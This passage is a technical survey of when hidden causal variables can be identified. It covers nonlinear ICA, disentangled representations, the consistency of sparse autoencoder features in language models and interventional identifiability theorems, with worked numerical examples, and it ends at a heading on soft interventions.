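Causal discovery is much harder when the mixing function g is unknown. If the variables are known, observation can usually show at least which pairs have an edge between them. Suppose the variables are hidden, and Z₁ influences Z₂ through Z₂ = 0.6Z₁ + ε₂, with X₁ = Z₁ and X₂ = Z₂. The same data also fit a model in which the hidden variables are Z₁ and ε₂, there is no arrow between them, and the mixing is X₁ = Z₁, X₂ = 0.6Z₁ + ε₂. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation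 models*, show that any linear causal model without cycles can be rewritten in this way as a mixture of independent noise terms.

Even independent hidden variables, with no arrows to find, can be impossible to recover.

### Rotating Gaussian variables

Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and define

A = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2

B = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2

A and B also have variance 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, so they are independent Gaussians too. A model with A and B as its hidden variables generates exactly the same data as the original if its mixing function first converts them back to Z₁ and Z₂.

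The two models predict different results for interventions. Suppose the measured activations are X = (Z₁, Z₂), and a text produces (1, 1). Setting Z₁ to zero changes the activations to (0, 1), but setting A to zero changes them to (0, 0).

A and B are the original variables rotated by 45 degrees (and reflected). Any other angle also gives independent standard Gaussians, because their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin. With 768 hidden variables, a rotation has 294,528 free angles, and the data determine none of them.

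This ambiguity disappears if the variables are non-Gaussian and the mixing is linear. Plotted against each other, two independent uniform variables fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, where one coordinate can reach its maximum only if the other is zero, so the rotated variables are dependent. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the linear transformation that makes the variables independent, and recovers them up to order, sign and scale. LiNGAM uses the same idea to find the direction of causal arrows between known variables.

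### Independent but wrong

ICA no longer gives a unique answer if the mixing can be nonlinear. For example, a growth chart converts a child's height into a percentile among children of the same age. At every age, 10% of children are below the tenth percentile, so age and percentile are independent. Together they determine the child's height. Age and height percentile could therefore be the independent hidden variables behind data on age and height, but so could height and the child's age percentile among children of the same height.

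In general, the construction keeps X₁ and replaces X₂ with

U = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

which is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of X₁. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace this construction to Georges Darmois in 1952. It works equally well after replacing X₁ with almost any smooth function of X₁ and X₂, which gives endless solutions. Assuming a particular non-Gaussian distribution for the hidden variables doesn't help, because each solution can be stretched to have that distribution.

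Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that nonlinear independent component analysis always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and showed how to construct families of them. Their 1999 journal paper is now the usual reference for this result. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the "absurd" consequence that independence alone would allow any measured variable to count as one of the hidden ones.

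### Twelve thousand attempts

A representation is "disentangled" if each learned variable tracks one factor, such as colour or position. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that learning such representations from unlabelled images, which many researchers had hoped neural networks could do, is impossible without assumptions about both the method and the data. For any set of independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many alternative sets that have the same distribution and generate the same data, but in which every variable depends on every original factor.

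One way to build such an alternative is to convert each factor to a Gaussian, rotate the result, and convert back. For two uniform factors with values (0.9, 0.9), the Gaussian values are (1.28, 1.28). A 45-degree rotation gives (1.81, 0), which converts back to (0.97, 0.5). The new variables are uniform and independent, but each depends on both original factors.

Real images might still have enough structure for the methods to work in practice. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, covering six methods at six settings each, with 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. All the methods were versions of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few random variables and then reconstructs the image from them. The researchers knew the true factors, so they could score how well each model had separated them.

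On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those models without labels. Reconstruction error, for example, was a poor guide. The settings that scored best on one dataset and measure matched or beat a random choice only 55% of the time on a different dataset and measure.

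Other information can make up for missing labels. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that nonlinear ICA becomes identifiable when the data are time series with suitable patterns, or when the distributions of the hidden variables change enough across known groups. Each group adds constraints. For example, if children in two countries grow at different rates, a height percentile calculated from the pooled data will generally depend on age within each country, so it can't be an independent variable. Theorems about interventions on hidden variables also rely on such comparisons between distributions.

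### What sparsity adds

SAEs have the same problem. Their loss combines the reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty proportional to ‖z‖₁, the sum of the feature strengths. The reconstruction error doesn't change if any invertible map R remixes the feature strengths and the decoder undoes it. R has to be linear because a standard SAE has a linear decoder, but it can still be any rotation, so only the sparsity penalty can favour one set of features over another.

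Suppose two features point along the axes of a plane, and compare them with the same pair rotated by 45 degrees:

| Activation | Penalty with the original features | Penalty with the rotated features |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), only the first feature present | 3 | 4.24 |
| (3, 3), both features present | 6 | 4.24 |

The penalty favours the original features if they usually occur separately. If they usually occur together at equal strength, it favours the rotated pair, in which one feature represents the combination.

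The features an SAE learns also depend on how many it can have. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features and use two of them for a blue square. An SAE with room for nine can give each combination its own feature and use only one for a blue square. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the larger SAE has a lower sparsity penalty, even though its features don't match the network's separate representations of colour and shape.

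*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) loss also rules out some natural hierarchies. In an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another feature is active. A feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, therefore can't coexist with one for "digits in base64". Larger SAEs do split their base64 feature into narrower ones. The loss would force this split anyway, so it doesn't show that the network lacks the general concept.

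### When sparsity is enough

Sparsity can still identify features in some cases. Dorrell shows that the loss stably recovers features that are sparse and independent. Barez and colleagues cite classical results that guarantee recovery when the feature directions are close enough to perpendicular, but they think strong overlaps are probably unavoidable in language models.

When the dictionary of feature directions is known, a standard theorem gives a condition under which an activation has only one sparse decomposition. If no two directions have a cosine above μ in absolute value, and the activation combines fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) features, then no other combination of that many features or fewer gives the same activation.

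This guarantee is too weak for a typical SAE, which might have 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses a bound which implies that at least one pair of these feature directions has a cosine of 0.0325 or more. The theorem therefore covers combinations of at most 15 features, however well the SAE is trained. Larger combinations may still be unique, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

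An activation may not have a unique decomposition into features. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The activation (2, 1) is 2 times the first plus 1 times the second, but it is also 1 times the first plus 1.41 times the third. Both combinations use two features. The penalty ‖z‖₁ is lower for the second combination, but the common TopK design only fixes the number of active features, so it does not favor either one.

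*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a more realistic condition, requiring features to be nearly perpendicular only within the combinations that occur in the data. It proves that if these combinations are also varied enough (for instance, no two features always occur together) and the reconstruction error is low, two separately trained SAEs will have nearly the same features and feature strengths, apart from order and sign. But their agreement doesn't show that either has found the variables the network uses, since both could have learned a single "blue square" feature when the network uses separate variables for color and shape.

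### How much trained dictionaries disagree

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of eight sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest, 657 had no close match among the 768 features of the smallest. Adding such features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so the features captured information it had missed. This could mean that there is one true list of features and small SAEs find only part of it.

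Their other experiment is harder to reconcile with a single list. They trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features, to see whether those directions were combinations of simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so many features may be only partly composed of simpler ones.

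SAEs of the same size can also learn different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of them when only the random seed changed. SAEs that used the ‖z‖₁ penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song and colleagues, 2025), however, argues that high consistency is attainable.

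Nelson and colleagues object that consistent directions aren't enough, because two SAEs with similar dictionaries can still use different features for the same activation. They measured both kinds of agreement between training runs. One of their designs allows negative feature strengths, and another also discourages overlap between features that are active together and calculates the strengths in several steps. The synthetic data come from a known sparse dictionary:

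| Design | Synthetic data: similarity of directions | Synthetic data: overlap of active features | Pythia-160M: similarity of directions | Pythia-160M: overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| All three changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The full design is almost perfectly consistent across seeds when the data are sparse combinations of fixed directions, but on a language model it is slightly less consistent than the standard design. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to training, which may reach different solutions even if one is best. Disagreement between seeds therefore does not prove that the loss itself fails to determine the features.

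Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other features have little effect individually, but they reflect low-dimensional subspaces that also recur. Different runs split these subspaces into different features, much as the rotated Gaussians A and B describe the same plane as Z₁ and Z₂.

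Another option is to change the network to suit the theory. Miller and colleagues trained an SAE with a penalty on overlapping directions, inserted it into Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around it. Accuracy on school maths problems didn't fall significantly as the penalty increased. This method may make the modified model's features easier to identify, but they aren't necessarily the features of the original model.

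### Measured variables with a single hidden parent

Observation can go further if the mixing has a simple structure. One common assumption is that each measured variable has only one hidden parent. Suppose four test scores correlate 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with the ability they measure. Either all four measure the same ability, or the first two measure one ability and the last two another, with a correlation of 0.5 between the abilities. Writing r₁₂ for the correlation between scores 1 and 2, and so on, the two cases give:

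| Product of correlations | One ability | Two abilities |
|---|---|---|
| r₁₂ × r₃₄ | 0.302 | 0.302 |
| r₁₃ × r₂₄ | 0.302 | 0.076 |
| r₁₄ × r₂₃ | 0.302 | 0.076 |

The products show which scores belong together, even though nobody has measured the abilities. Methods that restrict the mixing in ways like this can recover the causal graph of the hidden variables, either completely or up to its Markov equivalence class, depending on their other assumptions. Such restrictions are doubtful for neurons, because many respond to several apparently unrelated concepts.

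### Recovering layers of the graph

Welch, Zhang and Uhler (2024), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data*, allow every hidden variable to affect every measured one. They assume instead that the mixing is linear, X = HZ, and that each hidden variable is a nonlinear function of its direct causes plus independent Gaussian noise:

Zᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of Zᵢ) + εᵢ

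They group the variables into layers by the longest path from each variable to one with no effects. In the graph Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃ with a further arrow Z₂ → Z₄, unlimited data reveal the following:

| Layer | Variables | What the data reveal about the variables | What the data reveal about their noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Z₁ | Z₁, up to scale | ε₁, up to scale |
| 1 | Z₂ | A mixture of Z₂ and Z₁ | ε₂, up to scale |
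| 0 | Z₃ and Z₄ | Mixtures of all four variables | Mixtures of ε₃ and ε₄ |

The method starts at the bottom of the graph and uses the curvature (second derivative) of the log-density. Z₃ has no effects, so it appears in the log-density only in the term −(Z₃ − f₃(Z₂))²/2σ₃², where σ₃² is the variance of ε₃. The curvature along Z₃ is therefore −1/σ₃² everywhere. Z₂ also appears inside the nonlinear functions f₃ and f₄, so the curvature along Z₂ varies from point to point. Directions with constant curvature involve only the bottom layer, so the method can separate that layer and repeat the search on the rest. It then uses nonlinear regression to predict each layer from the layers above, which leaves a mixture of that layer's noise terms.

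Welch and colleagues prove that no finer separation is possible in general. ε₃ and ε₄ are independent Gaussians in the same layer, so rotating them (after rescaling) doesn't change the data, just as with Z₁ and Z₂ in the first example. In a chain, each layer has only one variable, so the method recovers every noise term. If the hidden variables have no arrows between them, they all share one layer and the method can't separate any of them.

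Recovering the noise still doesn't determine what the variables are. If we replace Z₂ with Z₂ + 5Z₁, the new variable is still a nonlinear function of Z₁ plus the same noise. The equations for Z₃ and Z₄ then have to subtract 5Z₁ to get back the original Z₂, which adds arrows from Z₁ to both. The two graphs fit the data equally well, but holding Z₂ at zero is a different intervention from holding Z₂ + 5Z₁ at zero.

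The method also needs accurate estimates of the curvature. When Welch and colleagues supplied the exact curvature in simulations of a four-variable chain, the recovered noise terms had an average correlation of at least 0.999 with the true ones. When they estimated the curvature from samples, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.45, and 50,000 samples gave no clear improvement over 1,000.

Linear mixing resembles the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, but the theorem requires at least as many measured variables as hidden ones. It therefore doesn't apply to a layer that represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which is the case SAEs are meant to handle. Most recent work on identifying hidden variables instead assumes interventions on each of them. Welch and colleagues question how realistic this is, since a variable that someone can intervene on directly is arguably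 no longer hidden.

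## One intervention per hidden variable

Observational data can leave hidden variables mixed with their own causes, and interventions can separate them. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2023) shows that when everything is linear, observational data plus one intervention on each hidden variable are enough, and that in the worst case fewer interventions are not. For d hidden variables, the worst case is therefore d interventions, one more than for known variables that an experimenter randomises one at a time.

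The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The hidden variables follow a linear causal model without cycles, so each is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise.
- The measured data are a linear mixture X = GZ, without measurement error and with at least as many measured variables as hidden ones. Nobody knows the matrix G, but it is the same in every dataset.
- Each intervention changes the rule for exactly one hidden variable. The experimenter needn't know which one.

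How much the data then determine depends on the kind of intervention:

| One intervention on each hidden variable | What the data determine, apart from labels and units |
|---|---|
| Perfect | The causal graph, the strength of every arrow and the mixing |
| Soft | Which variables are upstream of which |

The proof uses only covariances, so the theorem covers Gaussian noise, for which independent component analysis fails.

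### A rival that survives the first intervention

Squires and colleagues give an example with two hidden variables, where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent Gaussian noise terms with variance 1:

Z₂ = ε₂

Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁

X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂

X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂

The experimenter records X₁ and X₂ undisturbed, then intervenes on Z₂ by cutting its variance from 1 to ¼. Now consider a rival model with two independent hidden variables, W₁ and W₂, and no arrow between them:

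X₁ = −2W₁ + 4W₂

X₂ = 2W₁ − 3W₂

Both have variance 1 at first, and the intervention reduces the variance of W₂ to ¼. The rival reproduces both datasets exactly. The table lists covariance matrices row by row. Its last row adds a third dataset, from a perfect intervention that gives Z₁ a variance of ¼ and removes the arrow from Z₂.

| Dataset | True model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | [[20, −16], [−16, 13]] | [[20, −16], [−16, 13]] |
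| Intervention on Z₂ | [[8, −7], [−7, 25/4]] | [[8, −7], [−7, 25/4]] |
| Perfect intervention on Z₁ | [[5, −3], [−3, 2]] | No match |

The rival can't match the third dataset with an intervention on either of its variables. If the intervention changes W₁, W₂ alone still gives X₁ a variance of at least 16, but the variance in the data is 5. If it changes W₂, W₁ still gives X₂ a variance of at least 4, but the variance in the data is 2.

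The rival still fits the data after the first intervention because W₂ is Z₂ and W₁ is Z₁ + Z₂, which is the noise term ε₁. The rival represents the effect of Z₂ on Z₁ in the mixing instead of as an arrow between hidden variables. Someone who could measure Z₁ and Z₂ directly would have found the arrow using the first two datasets, since changing the variance of Z₂ also changes the variance of Z₁.

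### What the inverse covariance shows

The proof compares inverse covariance matrices. For a linear model, the inverse covariance matrix corresponds to a sum of squares with one term per hidden variable, equal to that variable's squared noise divided by its noise variance. Intervening on one variable changes only that variable's term.

| Dataset | Sum of squares | Change from observational data |
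|---|---|---|
| Observational | (Z₁ + Z₂)² + Z₂² | None |
| Intervention on Z₂ | (Z₁ + Z₂)² + 4Z₂² | 3Z₂² |
| Perfect intervention on Z₁ | 4Z₁² + Z₂² | 4Z₁² − (Z₁ + Z₂)² |

Z₂ has no causes, so its old and new terms are both multiples of Z₂². The change therefore involves a single combination of the measured variables, and its matrix has rank one. Z₁ has a cause, so its old term involves both hidden variables, while its new term involves only Z₁. This change involves two combinations, so its matrix has rank two. Squires and colleagues prove that, for any number of hidden variables, the rank is one if the target has no causes and two otherwise.

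An experimenter who sees only X₁ and X₂ can now recover the model. The three inverse covariances are [[3.25, 4], [4, 5]], [[6.25, 7], [7, 8]] and [[2, 3], [3, 5]].

Subtracting the first from the second gives [[3, 3], [3, 3]], which corresponds to 3(X₁ + X₂)². The first intervention's target therefore has no causes and is proportional to X₁ + X₂. This sum has variance 20 + 13 − 32 = 1 in the observational data, so its term there is (X₁ + X₂)².

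The second intervention doesn't change that term. Subtracting it from the third matrix gives [[1, 2], [2, 4]], or (X₁ + 2X₂)², so the other hidden variable is proportional to X₁ + 2X₂. Z₁ is half of this, but the scale is arbitrary.

Subtracting the same term from the observational matrix gives [[2.25, 3], [3, 4]], the matrix of the quadratic form (1.5X₁ + 2X₂)². The combination 1.5X₁ + 2X₂ is the noise of Z₁ and equals Z₁ + Z₂, so Z₁ = −Z₂ + noise, which is the original rule.

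### Peeling off the variables in causal order

With more variables, the algorithm works down the graph from the variables without causes:

1. Invert the covariance matrix of each dataset and subtract the observational one.
2. Find a difference of rank one. Its target has no causes, so record its direction, meaning the combination of measured variables that it involves.
3. Project the remaining differences onto the space perpendicular to all recorded directions, and find one that now has rank one. All the direct causes of its target are among the variables already found. Record the new direction.
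4. Find out which earlier variables this target depends on by leaving out one recorded direction at a time from the projection. If the rank is still one, the variable for that direction is not a direct cause. Otherwise, mark it as upstream, together with everything upstream of it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every intervention has a target.
6. If the interventions are perfect, express each inverse covariance in the recorded directions and factor it into a triangular matrix and its transpose. Each intervention changes one row of the triangular matrix, and the new row gives the target without any admixture of its causes. The mixing and the arrow strengths follow.

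The running time grows with the square of the number of interventions times the cube of the number of measured variables. For 768 of each, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ basic operations, which is manageable on modern hardware.

### What soft interventions leave open

A soft intervention gives the causal order but doesn't tell a variable apart from the same variable with some of its causes added. Suppose that Z₃ influences Z₂, and both influence Z₁. The experimenter makes one soft intervention on each variable. The one on Z₃ changes its variance, and the others change the rules as follows:

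| Variable | Usual rule | Rule after a soft intervention on it |
|---|---|---|
| Z₂ | Z₃ + ε₂ | 2Z₃ + ε₂ |
| Z₁ | Z₂ + Z₃ + ε₁ | 2Z₂ + 4Z₃ + ε₁ |

Now define Y₃ = Z₃, Y₂ = Z₂ + 3Z₃ and Y₁ = Z₁ + 2Z₃. The same data follow these rules:

| Variable | Usual rule | Rule after a soft intervention on it |
|---|---|---|
| Y₂ | 4Y₃ + ε₂ | 5Y₃ + ε₂ |
| Y₁ | Y₂ + ε₁ | 2Y₂ + ε₁ |

The first model has a direct arrow from Z₃ to Z₁, and the second model doesn't. They agree only on the order of the variables. A perfect intervention on Z₁ would distinguish them, because it would make Z₁ independent of Z₃, while Z₁ + 2Z₃ would still depend on Z₃.

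Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal (2024) prove in *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* that no number of soft interventions is enough to identify all the parameters, even when the noise is non-Gaussian.

Some soft interventions don't even reveal the order. If an intervention on Z₁ in the two-variable example only shrinks the noise ε₁ and leaves the rule Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁ in place, the rival with independent variables fits all three datasets. Squires and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. Adding a constant to a variable, as steering does, doesn't reveal the order either, because it leaves the covariances unchanged and the rival predicts the same shift in the averages of X₁ and X₂. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) shows that this problem is general for linear models with unknown mixing. Shifts of known size reveal each variable's total effect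 on the measured data but don't separate the arrows from the mixing.

### What "necessary in the worst case" means

The necessity half of the theorem is that, with fewer than d interventions, the data fit more than one answer for some models and choices of targets. The proof leaves one variable that has a cause without an intervention and replaces it with its own noise term, as the rival did with W₁. Interventions on the other variables can't detect this replacement.

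Some graphs require fewer than d interventions. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, call it "impossible" to recover the graph without intervening on every hidden variable, which is too strong. Squires and colleagues themselves give a counterexample. In the two-variable model, suppose the experimenter has observational data and intervenes only on Z₁. The difference has rank two, so Z₁ has a cause, which must be Z₂, and this one intervention is enough to determine the graph.

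It hasn't settled what the variables are. Squires and colleagues report only preliminary computational evidence on this point, but their example can be worked out exactly. Take

V₁ = (7Z₁ − 2Z₂)/√65

V₂ = −(8Z₁ + 7Z₂)/√65

In the observational data, V₁ has variance 2, V₂ has variance 1 and their covariance is −1, the same as for Z₁ and Z₂. After the perfect intervention on Z₁, both pairs have variances ¼ and 1 and covariance 0. A model with V₁ and V₂ as its hidden variables therefore has the same graph and arrow strength as the model with Z₁ and Z₂, and fits both datasets equally well.

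Extra information can reduce the number of interventions needed. Dadgostari and Nazemi study linear models that may contain feedback loops, assuming the experimenter already knows how the measured data respond to a push on each hidden variable. Then d − 1 further interventions are enough exactly when the one variable not intervened on directly causes all the others. Otherwise, all d are necessary, unless the experimenter knows in advance which causal arrows are possible. The saving is smaller than it looks, because one way to learn the responses is to push every hidden variable by a known amount, and these d pushes are not counted.

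Leyes Carreno and colleagues prove that with non-Gaussian noise, one perfect intervention per hidden variable is again sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. The worst-case count doesn't fall because replacing a variable that was never intervened on with its own noise term fits such data too. But with non-Gaussian noise, the result holds even when there are more hidden variables than measured ones. That would matter for a network layer that represents more concepts than it has dimensions, where covariances alone are not enough.

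The observational dataset matters too. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) gives a two-variable model that can't be identified from one intervention on each variable without observational data. The count of d also applies only when each intervention changes one hidden variable. If interventions can change several at once, about log d interventions can be enough under the assumptions of *Beyond identifiability* (2026).

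Fewer interventions can still identify some of the variables. In the original example, the first intervention identified Z₂ up to scale and left only Z₁ ambiguous. Someone who cares about one variable may not need to intervene on all the others, particularly if that variable has no causes.

### Tests on simulated and single-cell data

In practice, covariances are estimated from data, so no difference has a rank of exactly one. Squires and colleagues therefore treat a matrix as rank one if its largest singular value accounts for at least 99% of the sum of the squared singular values. They tested the algorithm with this rule on 500 random models with five hidden and ten measured variables, using between 2,500 and 250,000 samples. With more samples, the errors in the mixing and the arrow strengths fell, and the algorithm identified all the targets correctly in more of the models. The simulated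 interventions were perfect and had large effects, raising the target's noise variance from between 2 and 4 to between 6 and 8.

A second test used data on 90,000 lung-cancer cells in which biologists had overexpressed 83 mutant versions of the gene KRAS. Squires and colleagues fitted a model to ten of the mutations and 100 genes, treated it as the truth, and generated new data from it. The algorithm recovered this model, but its arrows were weaker than in the first test, and the simulations used between 1 million and 100 million samples, at least eleven times as many as in the real dataset.

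Squires and colleagues then ran the algorithm on the real measurements for all 83 mutations and 83 genes, which leaves about 1,100 cells per condition if evenly divided. In the resulting graph, several mutations at G12 and G13, two positions known to drive cancer, targeted hidden variables with many descendants. Five hidden variables were associated with survival among 589 lung-cancer patients. This is mild evidence that the output reflects some biology, but nobody knows the true graph, and they describe the results as exploratory.

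The algorithm also assumes that there are as many hidden variables as interventions and that each intervention acts on a different one. Here, that means 83 mutations acting on 83 hidden variables. This is hard to believe for mutations of a single gene, because similar mutations could easily affect the same process, and one mutation could affect several.

### The assumption that does the most work

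The theorem's most important assumption is that each intervention has a single target. The algorithm still finds the causal order without perfect interventions, but if an intervention changes several variables, the difference between inverse covariances can have a higher rank, and then the peeling procedure cannot start.

The assumption is partly testable. Squires and colleagues propose checking whether each difference has rank two or less. In simulations with 2,500 samples, this check distinguished single-target from two-target interventions much better than chance. But it can miss violations, because an intervention on two hidden variables also gives a difference of rank two if there are no arrows between the hidden variables.

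The single-target assumption also determines which variables the method finds. Many linear recombinations of the hidden variables describe the same observational data, and the theorem identifies the one in which each intervention changes a single rule. For example, the two neurons from earlier have activations a and b, and later layers use sentiment, (a + b)/2, and topic, (a − b)/2. Suppose an experimenter replaces a with random values, then does the same to b, each time recording a later layer that is a linear mixture of the two. If the other assumptions hold, the algorithm will correctly return a and b. To get sentiment and topic instead, the experimenter would need interventions that each change one of them without changing the other.

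## How the requirement changes with the assumptions

The requirement of one intervention per hidden variable comes from a theorem that assumes everything is linear and each intervention has a single target. Other theorems relax or replace these assumptions, and they require more or fewer interventions as a result. As before, d is the number of hidden variables.

### Polynomial mixing

Suppose a photograph shows two balls, and someone collects photographs in which the height of the second ball never changes. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, use data like these to find hidden variables when the mixing function is a polynomial. Their argument has two steps:

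1. Train an encoder that turns each measurement into d numbers, and a polynomial decoder that rebuilds the measurement from them. If the decoder has the same degree as the true mixing function and the reconstruction is perfect, each number must be a weighted sum of the hidden variables plus a constant. Take one hidden variable z and degree two. Both the encoder's output and its square must then be polynomials in z of degree at most two. If the output contained z², its square would contain z⁴.
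2. Require one output to stay constant across the data with a fixed variable. Suppose the experimenter fixed Z₁, and this output is 3Z₁ + aZ₂ + b. Z₂ still varies, so the output can only be constant if a is zero. The output is then Z₁, apart from its units and zero point.

Each fixed-value intervention identifies its own target, even if no one has intervened on the other variables, so identifying a single variable takes only one intervention. The theorem assumes nothing about the causal graph and little about the distribution beyond the variables being able to vary in every direction. But if a perfect intervention leaves the target random, Ahuja and colleagues prove only that the target stays mixed with at most a few other variables.

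The theorem also covers observational data that someone has sorted, such as photographs with the same background colour, so the data needn't come from an intervention. Sorting identifies the colour as a variable but doesn't show what it influences. Texts with exactly the same sentiment could serve the same purpose for a language model, if someone could judge sentiment that precisely.

A polynomial mixing function requires at least as many measured variables as the polynomial has terms, unless most of its coefficients are zero. A polynomial of degree three in ten hidden variables has 286 terms, and one of degree two in 768 hidden variables has 296,065.

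If the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, one fixed value per variable is no longer enough. Suppose an encoder outputs Z₁(1 + Z₂²) and Z₂. The first output generally depends on both variables, but it is constant when Z₁ is fixed at 0. When Z₁ is fixed at 1, the output varies with Z₂, revealing the mistake. Ahuja and colleagues prove that with enough different fixed values, the encoder approximately recovers the variable up to an invertible change of its scale.

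### How the score reveals the target

Other proofs compare whole distributions. The score is the gradient of the log-density, so each entry measures how fast the log-density changes along one variable. An intervention changes only one factor of the density, and so only one term of its logarithm. That term contains only the target and its direct causes, so only the score entries for those variables can change.

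The linear example from the previous section shows the pattern. In that example, Z₂ = ε₂ and Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁, and both noise terms are Gaussian with variance 1. The last row adds a second perfect intervention on Z₁.

| Comparison | Change in the entry for Z₁ | Change in the entry for Z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Observational data, then Z₂ with variance ¼ | 0 | −3Z₂ |
| Observational data, then Z₁ with variance ¼ | Z₂ − 3Z₁ | Z₁ + Z₂ |
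| Z₁ with variance ¼, then Z₁ with variance 1/9 | −5Z₁ | 0 |

The first comparison isolates Z₂, because Z₂ has no causes. The second changes both entries, because Z₂ causes Z₁. Comparing two perfect interventions on Z₁ isolates Z₁, because both remove the arrow from Z₂ to Z₁.

An experimenter can estimate the score only for the measured data, but can convert score differences between datasets into differences for any candidate encoder by multiplying them by the derivatives of its decoder. The mixing function adds the same term to the log-density of every dataset, and this term cancels when the scores are subtracted. With the rival variables W₁ = Z₁ + Z₂ and W₂ = Z₂, the third comparison gives differences of −5Z₁ and 5Z₁, so two entries change instead of one. The method therefore searches for the encoder with the fewest changed entries.

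*Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for linear mixing and sufficiently nonlinear causal rules. Under these assumptions, one perfect intervention on each variable identifies the graph and the variables up to scale, as in the fully linear case.

### Two interventions per variable

With general mixing, a pair of perfect interventions on the same variable is very informative. Suppose one intervention draws the brightness v of a scene from a Gaussian with mean 0 and the other draws it from a Gaussian with mean 1, both with variance 1. For any image, the logarithm of its density under the second intervention divided by its density under the first is v − ½, because everything else cancels, including the contribution of the mixing function. Estimates of the two image densities would therefore be enough to calculate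 the brightness of each scene without knowing how brightness affects the pixels.

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) proves that one such pair for every variable is enough to recover the graph, and the variables up to stretching. For d variables, this takes 2d datasets and no observational data. The experimenter has to know which datasets form a pair, but not which variable they share. The density ratio must also either always rise or always fall as the variable increases. A shift in the mean of a Gaussian meets this condition, but a change in variance alone doesn't.

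Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that one perfect intervention per variable, plus observational data, is enough when there are two hidden variables. The main difficulty is excluding a rival model that attributes the interventions to the wrong variables. Suppose one variable causes the other, and let r be the effect's density after an intervention on it, divided by its usual density given the cause. To exclude the rival model, they assume that intervening on the cause changes the average of some continuous function of r. They argue that this should hold unless the rules generating the variables with and without intervention happen to be precisely tuned to each other.

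For three or more variables, their proof shows that a pair of interventions on each variable is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. In a simulation with three variables, they gave their method the causal order but only one intervention per variable. The method still recovered approximately the right variables when they chose the intervention targets that fitted best.

In *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) show that the experimenter doesn't have to know the pairs if observational data are available. Their algorithm tries each possible pairing and looks for an encoder that satisfies certain conditions on the score differences. They prove that no encoder satisfies these conditions when the pairing is wrong. There are d! pairings for d variables, which is 40,320 for eight variables and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for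 twenty. Knowing the pairs greatly reduces the computation but not the number of interventions required.

In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out that knowing which single-target interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, apart from their names. Requiring pairs of interventions known to share a target is therefore a substantial assumption when nobody has yet found the variables.

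Restricting the causal rules brings the number of required interventions back down. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes a 2023 result by Buchholz and colleagues for hidden variables that follow a linear Gaussian model. Observational data plus one perfect intervention per variable are enough, even if the mixing is nonlinear and the intervention targets are unknown.

### Soft interventions

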